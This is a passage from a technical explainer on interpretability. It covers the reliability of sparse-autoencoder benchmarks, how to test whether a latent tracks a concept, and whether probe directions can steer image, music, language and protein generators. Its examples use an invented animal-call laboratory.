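He also trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where the correct features are known, and checked whether SAEs with higher benchmark scores had recovered those features better. Some of the results were:

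| Benchmark | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with recovery of known features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 | (not tested separately) |
| Automatic explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 | (needs real text) |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
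| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 |

The correlation of 0.70 comes from artificial tasks in which the probe had to detect a single feature that the SAE was large enough to learn. The correlation stayed positive when probes used more latents and when the tasks involved combinations of features.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. The benchmark then switches off the latents most linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. On the artificial data, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the benchmark switched off 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse.

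Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents for one profession and compares the damage to that profession's probe with the damage to the others. With ten latents switched off, the smallest difference in score it can reliably detect is larger than the average score. With 500 latents switched off, scores on both benchmarks also fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin advises against using either benchmark.

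The version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable benchmark Chanin tested. Averaging over many datasets makes the result depend less on the peculiarities of each one. This version also chooses the probe's penalty by cross-validation, so a bad setting is less likely to distort the result. Chanin attributes the improvement to both changes, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The improvement was smaller with five latents per concept, where the smallest reliable difference fell only from 0.012 to 0.008.

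Even this version did not reliably rank SAEs that differed in one setting. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. On several benchmarks, including the 113-dataset version with 16 latents, a different variant ranked first in each round of training.

The larger benchmark grew out of work by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who asked whether SAEs improve probing. According to Chanin's summary, probes on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression when labels were scarce or noisy, and when the test data differed from the training data. One might most expect a few clean latents to help in these conditions. If the invented laboratory only wants to detect alarm calls, it should probe the activations directly. An SAE is more useful for finding concepts that nobody has labelled yet.

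### Checking a claim about latent 417

Suppose a paper states that "latent 417 is the alarm-call latent" and presents the 20 recordings in which it is most active, all of them alarm calls. The latent might be on in only 300 of the 10,000 recordings, including 285 of the 1,000 alarm calls. Its precision would be 0.95 but its recall only 0.285, and a reader could not detect the low recall from the top 20 recordings. Readers should ask for both figures, measured on animals whose recordings were not used to choose the latent. Experts should also listen to a random sample of the alarm calls in which the latent is off. If these are all eagle alarms, "ground-predator alarm" is a better name, which the laboratory can test with new labels.

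The paper should report what the same search finds in an untrained SAE and in an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the model. Suppose latent 417 in the SAE being tested has an F1 score of 0.80, while the best latent scores 0.30 in the untrained SAE and 0.75 in the SAE trained on the untrained model. The SAE's training then accounts for much of the match, but the generative model's training accounts for very little.

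If someone retrains the SAE several times, a latent with the same behaviour should also appear in most of the runs, though the index 417 is specific to one SAE. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. If the latent appears in one run out of five, the concept may still be in the model's activations, but the SAE does not isolate it reliably.

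Finally, the laboratory should edit some recordings. It could replace an alarm call with an ordinary call by the same animal, keeping the volume and background noise the same. Latent 417 should switch off if it tracks alarm calls. The laboratory could then make an ordinary call louder without changing anything else. If latent 417 switches on, it responds at least partly to loudness, however well it matched the experts' labels.

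## Testing whether the model uses the concept when it generates

Editing recordings shows what activates a latent. A probe can detect a concept in activations that have no causal connection to the output (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025), so researchers edit the code instead of the recordings to test whether the latent affects what the model generates.

### A latent that the decoder ignores

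Suppose that alarm calls are harsh, scoring 80 on some scale, and other calls score 20. An encoder with two latents sets both to 1 for an alarm call and to −1 for any other call. The decoder computes

harshness = 50 + 30 z₁ + 0 × z₂

A probe on latent 2 alone is always right. But if we take an ordinary call and raise latent 2 from −1 to 1, the output still has a harshness of 20. Raising latent 1 by the same amount gives a harshness of 80.

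A probe trained on both latents doesn't show which one the model uses to generate. The usual penalty on large weights makes the probe weight the two latents equally, so moving the code by 2 along the probe's direction raises each latent by only 1.41. The harshness then rises only to 62, because part of the move goes into the latent the model ignores.

A VAE's training would probably remove a latent this useless, but other models aren't trained in a way that removes such latents. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the internal features that produce a probe's score in a language model. It treats them as a circuit separate from the one that generates the text, so that researchers can steer either independently.

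### Moving the code and judging the output

The invented laboratory can test its alarm-call probe as follows:

1. Rescale the probe's weights to a direction v of length 1, and choose a step s. The distance between the average alarm call and the average other call is a natural size to start with.
2. Encode 100 ordinary calls from held-out animals and decode them unchanged. This gives a baseline, since decoding alone alters the sound.
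3. Replace each code z by z + s·v and decode it. Repeat with smaller and larger steps, and try the opposite step on alarm calls.
4. Do the same with 20 random directions, using steps of equal length.
5. Mix all the outputs and have experts judge them without knowing how each was made. They decide whether each is an alarm call, whether it still sounds like the same animal, and whether it sounds like a real call at all.

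The results might be:

| Edit | Judged to be alarm calls | Caller still recognisable | Change in loudness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 90% | 0 dB |
| Random directions, on average | 7% | 84% | 0 dB |
| Probe's direction | 35% | 81% | −4 dB |

Editing the latent codes along the probe's direction produces an alarm-call rate 28 points higher than editing them along a random direction, so the decoder responds to the probe's direction. The edit also unintentionally makes the calls quieter.

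Random directions are a weaker control than they seem, because in 64 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the probe's direction and so hardly moves the code towards the concept. Much of its length may also lie along latents that the decoder ignores, in which case it changes the sound less overall. The laboratory should therefore also compare directions using step sizes that change the output by equal amounts.

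The probe's score cannot show whether an edit changed the concept in the output, because moving the code along the probe's weights raises that score whatever the decoder does. *RAPTOR* (2026) adjusted the size of its edits to language models until the probe's probability was about 0.9999 or 0.0001. It succeeded almost every time, but still needed another language model, blinded, to assess the text.

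A separate classifier can also give wrong scores if it guides the edits. In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered the protein model ESM-2 towards solubility. One resulting protein consisted entirely of the amino acid glycine. The solubility classifier that defined the steering objective gave it a 0.99 probability of being soluble, but ESMFold, which predicts protein structures, gave its fold a confidence of only 0.35. An independent classifier should be trained on different data and play no part in choosing the edit.

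### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

Suppose latent 1 sets the harshness of a call and latent 2 its loudness. Within each class, each latent has a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 because harsh calls tend to be loud. Alarm calls are on average 2 units harsher than other calls but no louder, so the difference between the class means is (2, 0).

If each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance Σ, the direction that best separates them is

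w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. Here that gives (1, −0.8), or (0.78, −0.62) after rescaling to length 1. The negative weight makes sense for detection, since a call that is harsher than its loudness would suggest is probably an alarm. With classes of equal size, this probe is right 95% of the time, while a cut-off on latent 1 alone is right 84% of the time.

The probe's direction works less well for editing than the difference of means. A step of 2 along the difference of means makes an ordinary call harsher by 2 and doesn't change its loudness. The same step along the probe's direction makes the call harsher by only 1.56 and also makes it quieter by 1.25.

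The difference of means isn't always better. If alarm calls were also louder by 1.6, the best probe would use latent 1 alone, while the difference of means would be (2, 1.6). Moving along the difference of means would then raise the loudness too, which is a side effect unless loudness is part of what makes a call an alarm. In a VAE whose latents are uncorrelated and vary equally over all recordings, the two directions are the same.

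Standardising the code can cause a similar mistake. Suppose a probe gives a weight of 1 to each of two standardised latents whose raw standard deviations are 1 and 0.01. The equivalent weights on the raw code are 1 and 100. Moving the raw code a distance of 2 in the direction of those weights would change almost only the second latent, shifting it by about 200 of its standard deviations. Making the move in the standardised code and then converting the result back avoids this.

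Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the difference in three language models. They constructed a series of directions from a discriminating one like w to the difference of means, and compared their steering effects when each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe. When steering towards truthful answers, the best probe had 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference of means, but for sentiment it did about as well (99 to 111%). In 59 of 60 cases across ten layers, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was.

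One can also train a probe specifically for steering. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026), the output of four language models was sensitive to a median of about 23 to 47 directions at a time, or roughly 1% of the available dimensions. Restricting probes to such directions improved steering by 17 to 118% and reduced their accuracy at detecting concepts by 3%.

Researchers have steered music generators with both kinds of direction. *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering* (2025) adds the weights of a linear probe to the activations. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) adds the decoder weights of an SAE latent, not the encoder weights that detect the concept.

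### Early work on GANs and diffusion models

Researchers edited codes this way before they had worked out the difference between the two directions. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) modelled each facial attribute as a flat boundary in the latent space and moved codes at right angles to it. *Diffusion Autoencoders* similarly moved codes in the direction given by a classifier's weights, for example to add a smile. Such edits often changed other attributes too. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* dealt with this by removing from each direction the part it shared with the directions for unwanted changes.

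In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could see the intended concept in edited images. They moved the latent codes of BigGAN, which generates scenes such as kitchens and lakes, in 1,280 directions and collected 5,120 written descriptions of the changes. From these they calculated one direction per word, such as "snow" or "festive". Other participants then saw an original image and four edited versions, and had to pick the version that showed a given word.

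Participants chose correctly 66% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. They were right 39% of the time when a direction came from one type of scene and was tested on another, and 44% of the time for pairs of words. The wrong options were edits for other words, which is a harder comparison than random directions. But a participant could pick "snow" correctly even if the edit had also removed the house, so the test doesn't measure side effects.

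In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) first applied two linear probes to the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. One marked which parts of the picture belonged to the main object, and the other estimated the depth of each part. At the last denoising step, the object probe had an overlap score of 0.85, compared with at most 0.30 on an untrained copy of the model.

They then shifted the object's outline by roughly 100 pixels in both directions and adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the shifted outline. After the model finished the picture, a separate program located the object. The object's median overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69 over 1,855 edits, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures, where large objects already overlapped their shifted outlines. The corresponding edit for depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

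Chen and colleagues compared these results with unedited pictures, not with random edits of equal size. Random edits were unlikely to move an object to a chosen place, though, so the result is still good evidence that the model uses these activations. The program that located the objects had also supplied the probe's training labels, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent. Changing the activations late in denoising could not move the object, even though the probe was most accurate at that stage.

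### Interventions on recent generators

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, studied the image generator FLUX.1, which tends to paint a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. They used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. They suppressed a latent for "red", alone or with three others, and an annotator judged 240 images per method without knowing which method had produced them:

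| Suppressed latents | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
| "Red" only | 56% | 0% |
| "Red" and three often active with it | 77% | 22% |
| "Red" and three found by tracing its causes | 82% | 14% |
| "Red" and three specific to the prompt | 23% | 76% |

The difference between 77% and 82% is not statistically significant, so tracing causes helped mainly by destroying fewer objects. Almost all of the damage came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry, where the edit destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images. Redness may be part of the model's representation of a strawberry.

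In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and used it to find the components responsible for an attribute. They then generated two images from prompts that differed only in that attribute and copied the outputs of 32 of the 1,375 components from one generation into the other. The attribute changed in 86% of cases, compared with 12.5% for 32 randomly chosen components.

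They also used the trained language model to steer images, and compared methods when each changed the image by the same amount on average. When little change was allowed, their method added the requested attribute 41% of the time, compared with 17% for Concept Sliders, an established method. When more change was allowed, the figures were 81% and 76%, so their method's advantage is mostly that it changes the image less. Another AI model judged the results, and they did not check its judgements against people's.

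A control edit for the wrong attribute can be more revealing than a random one. *LOCUS* (2026) copied internal states between pairs of generations in a model that produces images piece by piece. Copying states that differed in size changed the size in 17 of 22 pairs, but copying states that differed in another attribute also changed the size in 10 of 22. The same control for colour changed the result in only 5 of 24 pairs. *LOCUS* attributes the high control figure for size to an unreliable automatic judge, which would also make the 17 successes less certain.

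Steering protein generators produces large changes in predicted properties but greatly reduces confidence in the predicted structures. *Steering Protein Language Models* (2025) built its steering directions from contrasting sets of proteins, such as those with predicted thermostability above 70°C and below 50°C. When Zhang and colleagues applied this method to solubility, the average predicted probability of being soluble rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but the ESMFold confidence score fell from 0.66 to 0.32.

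*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) uses a diffusion model to move edited activations back towards those ESM-2 normally produces. At a medium steering strength, the gap between steering up and steering down was 3.5 standard deviations for hydrophobicity (how strongly a protein repels water) and 3.6 for charge. Without the correction, both gaps were below one standard deviation.

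The unsteered runs show why a baseline is needed. The correction alone raised hydrophobicity by about 1.8 standard deviations, and without the baseline someone might have credited that increase to steering. Repeatedly masking and regenerating parts of the protein, with no edit at all, lowered the average structural confidence of one set of stable proteins from 0.65 to 0.29. The loss of structure in this experiment therefore came mainly from the generation method.

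### Whether a good probe predicts control

The most direct test is to check, across many concepts, whether those with better probes are easier to control. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) runs a similar test on 24 yes-or-no concepts in language models, but its predictor is how well the concept can be read through the model's own output layer, not the accuracy of a newly fitted probe. Concepts that were easier to read this way responded more strongly to steering. That is plausible, because an edit that can be read through the output layer will also change the output.

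Ordinary detection scores look like a much poorer guide. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, probes with nearly the same AUROC had effects ranging from about a fifth as large as that of the difference of means to slightly larger. For each of four structural concepts in proteins, Hinjos and Urcelay picked the SAE latent that best detected it and fixed that latent at a chosen value during generation. The latent for zinc fingers was the best detector, with an F1 of 0.907, but fixing it never produced a zinc finger. Only the latent for helices consistently had the intended effect.

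The structures themselves may be part of the reason. A helix depends on neighbouring amino acids, while a zinc finger needs amino acids far apart in the sequence to fit together, which is hard to achieve by editing one position at a time. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf of the opposite mismatch, in which concepts can be steered but not decoded.

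### When an intervention fails

If the invented laboratory shifts the code and the model generates no more alarm calls than before, the laboratory has learned only that this edit, at this place and strength, doesn't increase them, and the model may still use the concept.

The edit may have moved the code outside the range that the decoder was trained on. In the example with harshness and loudness, a step of 4 along the probe's direction leaves an average ordinary call 5.8 standard deviations from the centre of the alarm calls, allowing for the correlation. The same step along the difference of means leaves it 3.3 away. The decoder rarely received such codes in training, so it might produce noise in either case.

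A code can also be atypical by being too close to the average. In Zhang and colleagues' study, steered protein activations shrank towards the mean until they resembled those of random amino-acid sequences. The laboratory should therefore compare edited codes with real ones in both respects, and try smaller steps.

The model may store the concept twice. Suppose the decoder produces an alarm call whenever latent 1 or latent 2 is positive, and both are positive for real alarm calls. Making latent 1 negative has no effect on an alarm call, because latent 2 is enough, but making latent 1 positive turns an ordinary call into an alarm. If the decoder instead needs both latents to be positive, making one negative removes the alarm, but making only one positive leaves an ordinary call unchanged. So the laboratory should try both adding and removing the concept, and edit several latents together.

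Mazur and colleagues found a case in which several edits were needed. They identified a latent that seemed to keep cats out of pictures of dogs. Inverting it never turned a dog into a cat in 36 attempts, and suppressing the dog latents did so only once. Doing both produced a cat 36% of the time, but the edit strengths also differed, so combining the edits may not explain all of the increase.

They also found that the result can depend on timing. Suppressing the latents for "cat" in the first two of four denoising steps removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it.

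The rest of the input can also block an edit. In the language models that Shafran and Geva studied, steering mostly promoted words that were already likely. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the top 2.5% of the vocabulary. An edit may therefore fail when its concept hardly fits the prompt, even though it would work with another prompt.

A failed intervention is more informative if the same procedure succeeds on something else. The laboratory could first try to change loudness, which experts can easily hear. If that works but the alarm edit turns none of 60 calls into alarms, the edit's true success rate is probably below 5%, provided that the calls are independent. If the loudness edit also fails, the procedure is probably at fault, and the laboratory learns little about alarm calls.
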